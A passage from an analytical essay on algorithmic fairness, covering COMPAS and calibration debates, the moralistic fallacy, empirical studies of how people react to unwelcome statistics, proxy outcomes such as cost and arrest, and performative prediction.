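| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not explain these differences. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50-50 and so harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven statistical measures of fairness, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten can be necessary for fairness, since nobody has been unfair to the people in room B.

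The example also counts against Northpointe, whose defence relied on equal PPV, one of the measures the coin predictor violates. PPV combines everyone above the cut-off, so it depends on how far above it those people are. Northpointe could still appeal to calibration, as Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp did.

Hedden accepts, however, that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and no influence on how anyone's coin lands. A single counterexample is enough to refute the norm that error rates must be equal between any two groups, but not a narrower norm about groups that have suffered injustice.

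Hedden answers that the unfairness may then lie in society, or in how people use the predictions, rather than in the predictor. He compares this to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city can keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes, which may work better than complicated exemptions. He admits that a separate remedy like this may be politically impossible, and that designers may then have good reason to alter a predictor that is fair in itself. This gives critics of COMPAS much of what they want in practice, but it would not support their claim that the score itself is biased.

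Unequal error rates could also be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in themselves. Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* treats the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as this kind of evidence. A designer who accepts many false positives to avoid a few false negatives in one group, but not in the other, may be giving less weight to the harm that false positives do to the first group. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

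A designer can treat both groups alike and still produce unequal ratios. In the court's example, the same rule applies to everyone, yet the ratio is 4 in group A and 0.25 in group B. In Hedden's example, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. An unequal ratio is a good reason to find out how the designers chose the cut-off. But if they used the same cut-off for both groups, and the groups' risks differ as in these examples, the ratio adds little to the case against them.

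### Whether fairness requires calibration

Northpointe's premise has problems too, because a flag can be equally predictive for every group and still be unfair to use. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer allows that a traveller's ethnicity might have some value in predicting terrorism, but he still sees reasons to leave it out of airport screening. Screeners are likely to give it too much weight, and an airport can spread the burden by searching everyone more thoroughly, although this makes queues longer. Even a perfectly calibrated screening score that used ethnicity would not settle who ought to bear the burden of security.

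More philosophers accept that calibration is necessary for fairness, usually because they think a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that every person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, point out that arguments about calibration also rely on a premise about how the scores' quality affects welfare in each group.

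Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, denies that calibration is necessary for fairness, using a hiring example. Five hundred men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The hiring committee ignores sex and correctly judges 90% of both qualified and unqualified applicants. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are. So 84% of the approved men are qualified but only 27% of the approved women, even though the false positive and false negative rates are 10% for each sex.

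Researchers usually test for bias in hiring with audit studies, in which they send employers identical applications under men's and women's names. This committee would pass such a test, and most people would say it treats women and men fairly. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no morally relevant difference between hiring and sentencing here, so he concludes that calibration is not necessary for fairness in sentencing either. He adds that if fairness required calibration, the men could complain of bias against them. They could still complain if the committee added a few points to every man's application, as long as approved men remained more likely to be qualified than approved women.

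Lippert-Rasmussen also applies one of Long's arguments to calibration. Long argued that black defendants have no grievance about a higher false positive rate, because a white defendant with the same answers would have received the same score. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that an unqualified man in his example has no grievance about calibration either, since he would have had the same 10% chance of approval as a woman.

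Hedden could object that the hiring example is about PPV, which he agrees is not necessary for fairness, rather than calibration, because the committee gives verdicts and not probabilities. But suppose the committee also has to state how likely each approved applicant is to be qualified. Of the 260 people it approves, 180 are qualified, so if it ignored sex it would give each of them 69%. This is too low for the men and much too high for the women. To be calibrated for each sex, the committee would have to give a man 84% and a woman with the same application 27%, which is the kind of unequal treatment that audit studies are designed to detect.

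So calibration can conflict with the norm that decision-makers should ignore group membership. Hedden discusses a similar conflict in a footnote, where the coins have no labels but every coin in one room lands heads 10% of the time and every coin in the other 30%. A predictor can then be calibrated only by using the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up the rule against using group membership. In hiring, many people would keep the rule instead. COMPAS does not test either view, because it is roughly calibrated by race without using race.

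Lippert-Rasmussen suggests only that a lack of calibration may be unfair except where it reflects a difference in base rates. He does not claim that judges should adjust COMPAS scores by race. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

### Base rate tracking

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another measure, base rate tracking. A score meets it if the average score minus the base rate is the same for every group. The measure is based on the norm that an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that they really differ.

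Eva thinks calibration is too strict. Hu describes Eva's example, in which an algorithm uses credit scores to rate the risk of young and old drivers. Among drivers with a risk score of 1/20, the true risk is 3/80 for the young and 1/40 for the old, so the algorithm overstates the risk of the old more than that of the young. At a score of 1/10, the error favours the old and cancels this out. Eva concludes that the algorithm is not unfair to either age group. Hu replies that this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit, who is worse off because of the error whatever happens to old drivers with bad credit.

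Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that every calibrated score tracks base rates, since its average in each group equals the base rate. Hedden's coin predictor is calibrated, so it meets Eva's measure too and is no argument against that measure. A score can also track base rates without being calibrated, for example if it is one sixth too high for everyone. Even this weaker measure conflicts with requiring that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that non-reoffenders do too, unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

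*Reevaluating COMPAS* checks the score against base rate tracking in four ways and finds significant deviations. ProPublica's table allows a cruder check, using flags instead of scores. COMPAS flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 percentage points, although their base rates differ by only 12. Turning probabilities into flags can exaggerate the difference between groups, so the gap in flags is no evidence against the estimates themselves. In the court's example, the average score in each group equals its base rate exactly, and the base rates differ by 20 points, but the high score goes to 60% of A and 20% of B, a gap of 40 points.

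### Equal selection rates

Some critics want a tool to flag, hire or admit the same share of each group, a standard researchers call statistical parity. Even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. In the court's example, such a predictor would flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Chouldechova finds statistical parity hard to justify for predicting crime but thinks it can suit hiring and university admissions.

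In 2016 the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian traced disagreements of this kind to two assumptions about data. Suppose a university wants to admit students by ability but can observe only their grades. The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that grades reflect ability about equally well for everyone, so the university can rely on them. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same ability, so a large gap in grades is mostly a distortion. A university that accepts the second assumption will tend to favour equal admission rates.

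"We're all equal" can also express a moral conviction that the university ought to treat the groups as equals whatever their abilities are now. If the university found a better measure of ability and the gap remained, the factual claim that the groups are equally able would be less plausible, but the moral claim would be unaffected because it isn't about ability. Someone who defends equal admission rates with the factual claim, and switches to the moral one when the evidence goes against them, is making a different argument in the same words. Someone who infers from people's equal moral worth that the gap in ability must be an illusion commits the moralistic fallacy.

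The other assumption, "what you see is what you get", is also ambiguous. It may mean that grades measure ability accurately, or that students deserve places according to their present ability, however they acquired it. A university could accept the first claim and reject the second, for example because some applicants went to much worse schools.

Even the factual version of "we're all equal" supports equal admission rates only if we add a norm. Suppose two groups have the same ability, but one has lower grades because its teachers mark more harshly. To conclude that it should admit both groups at the same rate, the university still needs the premise that it ought to admit students by ability rather than by grades. Few people would dispute this premise. If the groups' abilities differ, equal admission rates need a different premise, which many people would dispute.

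Hertweck, Heitz and Loi use two counterexamples to show that a natural rule for equalising selection rates does not always hold. The rule is that a decision-maker should equalise them if, and only if, the groups' predictive features, such as grades, differ because of social injustice or measurement errors.

Each half of the rule gives doubtful results in some cases. Suppose a factory has unjustly doubled the rate of lung disease in a poor district. If a hospital offered scans to equal shares of that district and a rich one, it would deprive the victims of care they need. Injustice caused the difference, but equal selection rates would make its effects worse. Or suppose a town is choosing a citizens' panel, and one neighbourhood happens to have more applicants who know local law. Nobody has wronged the other neighbourhood or measured its applicants badly, but the town may still want equal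 representation. Whether selection rates should be equal also depends on what the selection is for and whether it helps or harms those selected.

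## From an unjust result to the claim that the estimate is false

A person can want equal outcomes for two groups and still accept that the groups differ now. Some people instead deny the difference because it would be unjust. The microbiologist Bernard Davis named this step the moralistic fallacy in *Nature* in 1978. An editorial in the journal had suggested limiting research on the genetics of human behaviour because the results might threaten social values. Davis replied that blocking research on moral grounds keeps beliefs about the subject from changing, so people end up settling a factual question on moral grounds. He saw this as the reverse of deriving an "ought" from an "is".

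Davis's own target is not a clear case of the fallacy, since someone who wants to stop research on a question need not hold any view about the answer. They commit the fallacy only if they treat the answer they prefer as established. The argument now usually takes this form:

- If X were true, something bad would follow.
- Therefore, X is false.

A claim that implies a falsehood is itself false. But to conclude that X is false because something bad would follow from it, one must also assume that bad things do not happen, which nobody who complains of injustice can believe. If decades of neglect did raise the rate of reoffending in group A, the 40% figure is evidence of that harm, and a critic who rejects the figure as unjust discards that evidence.

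Russell's model of possible worlds, which she used to prove Hume's law, also shows why the reverse inference fails. In that model, what ought to happen depends only on which worlds are superb. If a different world were the actual one and the superb worlds stayed the same, what ought to happen would not change, but the number of people who reoffend might. So no list of claims about what ought to happen can entail that the rate in A is 20% rather than 40%.

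Davis also saw a practical danger in resting the case for racial equality on a factual assumption, because a single study could undermine the case. He thought people should rest it on moral conviction instead.

### What "ought implies can" permits

One widely accepted principle does lead from an "ought" to an "is": if someone ought to do something, they can do it. In the court's example, every defendant with a high score ought not to reoffend, so the principle implies that every one of them is able to avoid it. This is compatible with a 60% risk, because the score predicts what people will do, not what they are able to do. All 600 high scorers in A may have been able to obey the law, even though 360 of them reoffended.

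A reformer might apply the principle to groups, arguing that A and B ought to have the same rate of reoffending and therefore can. This stretches the principle, which is about people's duties. "The rates ought to be equal" may mean only that equal rates would be better, which doesn't imply that anyone can bring them about. Even if the inference works, it shows only that the rates could be equal, perhaps after years of better schooling. It doesn't change the rates in the two years the court measured, which were 40% and 20%.

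The principle that ought implies can is more useful against a claim that something is impossible. Suppose someone argues that courts ought to use scores that meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, that courts therefore can, and that the theorem must be wrong. This argument is valid, but so is the reverse one, which starts from the theorem and concludes that courts have no such duty. To be sure of the duty, the critic would first have to know that courts can fulfil it, and they can't know that without finding a mistake in the proof.

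### Reasonable doubts that resemble the fallacy

People who doubt an unwelcome estimate often have a better reason than disliking it, such as knowing that the field has a record of biased measurement. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and only 40% of those in group B. Arrest records would then show rates of 40% and 20%, as in the court's table, even though the true rate is 50% in both groups.

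A critic who doubts arrest records for this reason should also doubt them when they show a welcome result. If the same records showed that reoffending in A had fallen after a reform the critic supported, they would need some reason to think that policing had stayed the same before accepting the drop. A critic who doubts the records only when the result is unwelcome is probably judging them by whether they like the result.

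It is also reasonable to ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Journalists face it as well as scientists, as *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* argues from reporting on subjects such as COVID-19 and tobacco. As with the court's cut-off for detention, the worse it would be to act on a false claim, the more likely the claim should be before anyone acts on it. A claim that is 80% likely may pass one threshold and fail a stricter one, but it is 80% likely either way. (Some philosophers think moral stakes can also change what a person may believe, which is a separate and more disputed view.)

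Someone who asks for more evidence should therefore say "not certain enough for this purpose" rather than "false", and be able to say what evidence would be enough. If they raise the threshold every time somebody meets it, they have in effect decided the claim is false.

People can decline to publicise a finding without denying it. A newspaper that leaves out the details of a suicide method is not claiming that the method doesn't work. But the case for silence rests on a prediction that publicity would cause harm, and such predictions can be wrong.

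Cory Clark, Maja Graso, Ilana Redstone and Philip Tetlock tested some of these predictions in 2023. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*, 983 online participants read excerpts from five real studies and an invented one on political intolerance. Two of the real findings were that female protégés benefit more from male mentors than from female ones and that children of same-sex parents do no worse than other children. A third of the participants said which of ten responses to each finding they would support, and the rest estimated how many American adults would support each response.

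The estimates were too high for harmful responses, such as keeping a group out of leadership positions, and too low for helpful ones, such as paying for more research. In a second study of 882 people, the researchers encouraged honest and accurate answers by promising to donate $100 to each cause that most participants supported and offering $100 gift cards for the best estimates. The results were largely the same. People who overestimated the harm were more likely to favour censoring research, as were conservatives and younger participants.

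These studies measured what people expected others to do about a finding, not whether they believed the finding themselves. The results weaken one common argument for withholding findings, but a finding that few people would misuse can still do harm if those few run a police force or a school.

### Anger at using a true rate

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and his colleagues had already introduced the term "forbidden base rates" for statistics that improve accuracy but offend some people. In one experiment, undergraduates judged insurance premiums that reflected the risk in each neighbourhood. Some students read only about the risk, while others also read that it was linked to the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. Among students told of the link, those most committed to racial equality were the least willing to use the rates and the angriest at people who did.

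In the next experiment, people used such rates themselves and learned only afterwards that the rates were linked to race. Those committed to racial equality then tried to reaffirm that they were fair-minded.

In both experiments, people objected to using the rates, and in the first they also condemned the person who used them. Neither reaction requires believing that the rates are false. A student could accept that houses in one neighbourhood burn down more often and still think that people whom discrimination has kept in poor housing shouldn't pay more for insurance. Insurance laws sometimes forbid this kind of pricing for similar reasons. So these experiments are evidence of a strong norm against using certain statistics, but not of the moralistic fallacy.

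### Condemning a judgment and making it

Later experiments also had participants rate accuracy. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 online participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. When asked who was more likely to be a doctor, 93% said the two were equally likely. They then read about "person X", who said the man was more likely, and rated this statement from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 2.1 for fairness, 2.3 for justice, 2.3 for accuracy and 2.4 for intelligence.

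Person X's answer follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is if the person is a doctor than if they are a nurse. Suppose that, of a man and a woman, one is a doctor and the other a nurse, and the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor because more doctors are men. Suppose doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, since nurses carry out some minor operations. If the man performed surgery, his odds of being the doctor rise from 7:3 to 70:3, a 96% chance. If the woman did, her odds rise from 3:7 to 30:7, an 81% chance.

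In another study, Cao and colleagues asked people for the numbers themselves. Each participant estimated how likely the man or the woman was to be the doctor, learned that this person had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could work out what each participant's second answer should have been. The averages for the 294 people in the surgery conditions were:

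| Person who performed surgery | First estimate | Second estimate by Bayes' rule | Second estimate given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 69% | 88% | 86% |
| Woman | 30% | 72% | 78% |

The participants, like person X, judged the man more likely to be the doctor. The gap between the man and the woman was 8 points in their answers but almost 16 in the answers implied by their own figures, so they moved some way towards equality, though the researchers emphasise how close the last two columns are.

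In a further study, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the chance that someone who had talked to air traffic control was a pilot, and their estimates averaged 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. After some filler questions, 79% said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. Participants again rated person X below the midpoint, with an average of 3.4 for accuracy. Even those who gave person X the lowest rating on every scale had estimated that the man was more likely to be a pilot than the woman, by about ten percentage points.

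This looks like the moralistic fallacy, because people called a statement inaccurate although their own estimates supported it. But some of them may have had a factual reason. If nurses never perform surgery, anyone who has performed it must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and person X is wrong. In the study that asked for numbers, a large minority (under 41% in each surgery condition) gave answers that implied this. If the same share of the first study's participants believed it, that would explain fewer than half of the 93% who answered "equally likely". People were still inconsistent in a variant about pilots, where the evidence was talking to air traffic control, which is less conclusive than performing surgery.

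The same difference in evidence makes another result harder to interpret. When 604 people judged a similar statement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, their ratings were close to neutral, and at least a third agreed with person X about each job. Men make up a similar share of butchers and doctors, so Cao and colleagues suggest that people care more about sexual equality in high-status jobs. But the butcher question asked about someone who had carved up a pig, which many people who aren't butchers also do, so it was easier to see that the person's sex might matter.

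The participants also punished person X. In one study, 402 people each received 30 cents and could give some of it away. They gave person X an average of 4 cents when X said the man was more likely to be the doctor, and 10 cents when X said the chances were equal. The researchers suggest a less hypocritical explanation, which is that both a sexist and a statistician might say what person X said, and participants may have assumed that sexists are more common. That could justify a low opinion of person X, but it doesn't explain the low rating for accuracy, since a sexist can be right about who is likely to be a doctor.

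Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the surgery task with two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, collecting 420 responses from each. They report that, across five experiments, the models reasoned about as well as people but condemned others for the same reasoning more strongly than people did. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker for the surgery question, because in at least 99% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. By Bayes' rule, the man and the woman are then both certain to be doctors, so "the man is more likely" is false on the models' own figures. But the models did not always follow those figures. When Claude gave its estimate before considering how many nurses perform surgery, its median answer was 95% rather than 100%.

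### Doubting a finding because of what would follow

A cleaner test of the fallacy keeps the claim the same and changes only what seems to follow from it. In one experiment from *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy to deal with it. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

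Here people doubted the estimate itself, even though a policy proposal is not evidence about the climate. The Democrats' answers stayed steady, but this doesn't show that they are immune, because neither policy may have threatened their values. In another experiment, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones. The exact figures deserve some caution. The experiments that Duke Today describes had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the two percentages for Republicans probably come from a few dozen people apiece.

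*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), a more recent paper by the same researchers, reports four experiments that paired issues on which liberals and conservatives did not disagree with liberal or conservative solutions. The two sides then disagreed about how important the issues were. People played a problem down when they disliked the solution and exaggerated it when they liked the solution. But someone can think a problem unimportant without denying any statistic about it, so this is weaker evidence of the fallacy than the experiment on warming.

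Another set of experiments, reported in *Reactions to male-favouring versus female-favouring sex differences* (Stewart-Williams, Chang and colleagues, 2021), used invented sex differences, so participants could not have read about them before. The researchers showed 492 people, mostly in Western countries, a made-up science article reporting that one sex either draws better or lies more. They chose these traits because neither is strongly stereotyped, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

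Both men and women reacted more favourably when the finding flattered women, by about half a standard deviation overall. When it flattered men, participants found it less plausible as well as more offensive, harmful and upsetting. They had expected the average man to prefer findings that flattered men, but men on average did not. The results were similar among 336 people in Southeast Asia. *People react more positively to female- than to male-favoring sex differences*, by Stewart-Williams, Wong and colleagues, found the same preference in a direct replication with 303 participants.

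The lower plausibility ratings suggest that people doubted the finding and didn't just dislike it or the researchers. Some may have had a better reason to doubt it, such as believing that past research on sex differences was biased in men's favour. But people who suspected the methods for that reason should also have rated the study as less well conducted when its result favoured men. Women did, while men thought it equally well conducted either way.

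## What it takes for an estimate to be true

Accusing someone of rejecting a true estimate on moral grounds assumes that the estimate is true, which critics often dispute. A tool's scores can closely match its records and still be wrong about the people it scores, for example because the records don't measure what the scores are supposed to mean. This objection, like doubts about uneven policing, is factual and doesn't commit the is-ought fallacy.

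### Cost in place of need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. It compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later health and costs. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

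The tool predicted the total cost of a patient's care over the next year and did not use race. Its estimates were about equally accurate for both races. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes for the lower spending, including poor transport, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

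The score was therefore roughly right about cost and wrong about need. To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in their outcome variable, and none of them used race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Outcome variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
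|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of the original tool's error. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people they enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

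The researchers found the fault by checking the scores against diagnoses and laboratory results, which are closer to what the programme is for. A calibration test that used cost as the outcome would not have revealed it. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. At equal scores, Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

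A hospital that only wanted to save money could reply that cost was what it meant to predict. The critic would then need a norm, such as that hospitals ought to give extra care to those who need it most. Even with a perfect measure of need, people could disagree about whether the places should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most. (The programme's designers assume that these are the same people.)

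### Arrest in place of offending

Risk scores in criminal justice usually predict arrests, so uneven policing can distort them. It can also distort their inputs, since a defendant's number of previous offences can reflect past racial bias in policing, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

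Suppose the court's table counts people as "reoffenders" only if the police rearrested them. Suppose also that, among low scorers, the police catch 80% of the people who reoffend in group A but only 40% in group B. Then the 40 rearrests among A's 400 low scorers imply 50 reoffenders, and the 80 rearrests among B's 800 imply 200. A low score means a 10% chance of rearrest in both groups, but a 12.5% chance of reoffending in A and a 25% chance in B. The score is calibrated for rearrest, but it makes B's low scorers look safer than they are.

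Researchers can use surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed to test whether uneven policing explains part of the gap in arrests between groups. Unlike additional arrest records, the answers do not depend on the police, although people forget and lie. Researchers can also check whether the gap shrinks for crimes that the police nearly always hear about, such as murder. If it does, uneven policing probably explains part of the gap.

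Kusner and Loftus argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many ethical concerns unresolved. In many neighbourhoods, for example, the police live elsewhere and may care less about the people they arrest. Correcting the estimates does not answer this complaint, because the complaint is about who holds power over whom.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The court in the running example released everyone, so it could count what all 2,000 people did. Real courts detain some defendants and banks refuse some applicants, so nobody learns what those people would have done.

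Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. Judges release 100 of them, and 20 reoffend. A model trained on these records will estimate a 20% risk for such a file. But the judges also saw the defendants in court, and they may have detained the ones who seemed most dangerous. If 50 of the 100 detained defendants would have reoffended, the true rate is 35%. From the records alone, we can tell only that the true rate is between 10%, if none of the detained defendants would have reoffended, and 60%, if all of them would have.

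Missing outcomes can bias an estimate in favour of either group. If judges release people in group A only when they seem unusually safe, a model trained on those releases will understate A's risk. Prejudice can also keep an estimate too high. A bank that wrongly believes a neighbourhood's residents are bad borrowers, and so never lends to them, will never collect the evidence that would correct its belief. Missing outcomes are therefore a good reason to doubt an estimate, but not by themselves a reason to think it is too high.

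Testing the model on more past cases doesn't help if those cases also lack outcomes for people who were refused loans or detained. A bank can get the missing outcomes by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In courts that assign cases to judges at random, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 9 reoffend, and a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 20 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, about 11 of the extra 20 reoffended. The comparison still provides no outcomes for defendants whom even the lenient judge detains.

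To collect the missing outcomes, a bank has to lend to people it would otherwise reject, and a court has to release people it would otherwise detain. Some of these borrowers will fall into debt they can't repay, and some of the people released will hurt somebody. The bank or court has to make a moral decision about how much of this harm to accept for a better estimate, and then it still has to decide how to use the estimate.

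### Smaller groups within a calibrated score

Even with the right outcome for everyone, a score can be accurate for large groups and inaccurate for smaller or overlapping ones. Hu illustrates this with a made-up tool that gives everyone in the table below a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk. Each cell contains the same number of people and gives the share in whom the outcome occurs:

| | Men | Women |
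|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Everyone | 92.5% | 67.5% |

Each of the first four rows averages 80%, so the tool is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. But it understates the risk for men and overstates it for women. Emily is a white woman of 20. The risk is 80% for white people, 67.5% for women and 70% for white women of her age. All three figures are correct for groups she belongs to, so calling one "statistically true" doesn't show that it is the right one to use for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn.

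Hu argues that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong can always be put into a group of their own. In the court's example, the 240 high scorers in A who did not reoffend form such a group, with a score of 60% and a true rate of zero. But nobody could have identified this group in advance, so its miscalibration is hardly a reason to fault the tool. Miscalibration in a group that the tool's makers could have identified, such as the women in Hu's table, is a much better reason.

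The obvious check is to compare scores with outcomes in smaller groups, but the groups soon become too small for reliable comparisons. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups. In a group of 25 people with an observed rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Computer scientists have developed methods called multicalibration, which calibrate a score in many overlapping groups at once. Hu accepts that these methods can make predictions more accurate but denies that they ensure a score means the same thing for everyone, since some groups will always be left out.

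Correcting Hu's tool can also create a new grievance. As with Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee, calibrating it by sex would require different scores for men and women with otherwise identical records. A man jailed as a result could object that courts ought not to punish people for being male.

### False beliefs about groups

Employers and landlords make estimates too, often without any records. Economists traditionally distinguish taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike of a group, from statistical discrimination, in which people judge individuals by their group's average because they can't observe each individual well. Statistical discrimination is sometimes called "efficient", on the assumption that people are right about the averages. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten leading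 economics journals and found that only seven tested whether people's beliefs about the groups were accurate.

They also ran a hiring experiment. They recruited 589 online workers in the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 workers' profiles and made a wage offer for each worker. An employer who hired someone earned one cent per correct answer, minus the wage. The employers then estimated each group's average score:

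| | Average wage offer (cents) | Score employers expected | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 30.7 | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| Indians | 32.9 | 34.8 | 36.4 |
| Men | 31.9 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Women | 30.9 | 32.1 | 35.0 |

Employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although Americans scored slightly higher (the difference in scores could be due to chance). Employers had mistakenly expected Indians to do better, and this mistake was more than large enough to explain the difference in wages. A researcher who saw only the wages and the actual scores would instead conclude that employers were prejudiced against Americans.

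The employers seem to have been sincere, since those the researchers paid for accurate estimates gave almost the same answers as the rest. After learning the true averages, the employers adjusted their offers to ten more workers toward what those averages implied. Bohren and colleagues propose this as a way to tell ignorance from hostility, because someone who dislikes a group is less likely to respond to the correct figures. The experiment may understate hostility, since the employers knew they were being studied and saw only written profiles.

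Outside the laboratory, such mistakes can last. An employer who rarely hires from a group has few chances to learn that its members are better than expected. Bohren and colleagues note that even a rational employer may keep a false belief if testing it by hiring would cost too much.

Correcting a false belief can also make things worse for the group with the grievance. The employers expected men to beat women by 1.9 points, but the actual gap was 3.3. An employer who knew the real gap and cared only about profit would have had a reason to offer women even less. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would still beat a randomly chosen man about four times in ten. She could complain that an employer ought to judge her on her own work, even if the employer was right about the average.

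### True averages with misleading implications

A belief about an average can be correct and still lead someone to false conclusions. Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that accurate generalisations about demographic groups can have a flaw that also affects generalisations with no moral importance. She separates a generalisation's accuracy from what people take it to imply about why it holds and where else it would hold. For example, the men in the hiring experiment did outscore the women. But the workers chose to sign up for an online task, so it would be a mistake to infer that women in general are worse at maths, let alone that they are so by nature.

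The base rates in the court's example could mislead in the same way. Suppose that in both groups, 50% of unemployed defendants and 10% of employed ones reoffend. If 75% of A and 25% of B are unemployed, the groups' overall rates are exactly 40% and 20%. Both figures are true. But someone who takes them to show what people in A are like will wrongly expect an unemployed defendant from A to be more likely to reoffend than an unemployed defendant from B. They may also expect the gap to persist in a town where both groups have jobs.

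Comparing defendants with the same employment status would expose the first mistake. Detecting the second takes different evidence, because the cause of reoffending may be something that often accompanies unemployment, not unemployment itself. An experiment that offered jobs to a random half of the defendants would help to settle which it is.

This argument doesn't apply to someone who believes that 40% of A reoffend but has no view about the cause, because there is no further error to correct. If the court based its scores on employment instead of group membership, it would still give high scores to three quarters of A and one quarter of B. A critic who thinks that A's unemployment is itself unjust could still object to jailing people because of it.

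### Predictions that people make true

Everything so far assumes that predicting an outcome doesn't change it. In the early twentieth century, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast invalidates itself by changing what people do. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the subject, later scholars answered that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, as long as small changes in the prediction have only small effects on the outcome. For example, suppose drivers stay away when the radio predicts a traffic jam, so that the actual chance of a jam is 100% minus the announced chance. An announcement of 50% will then be right.

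In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and three colleagues described mathematically how predictions can change the outcomes they predict, and named this performative prediction. They studied what happens when an organisation uses a model, collects the resulting data and retrains the model. Retraining can eventually stop changing the model because its predictions match the outcomes they help to produce.

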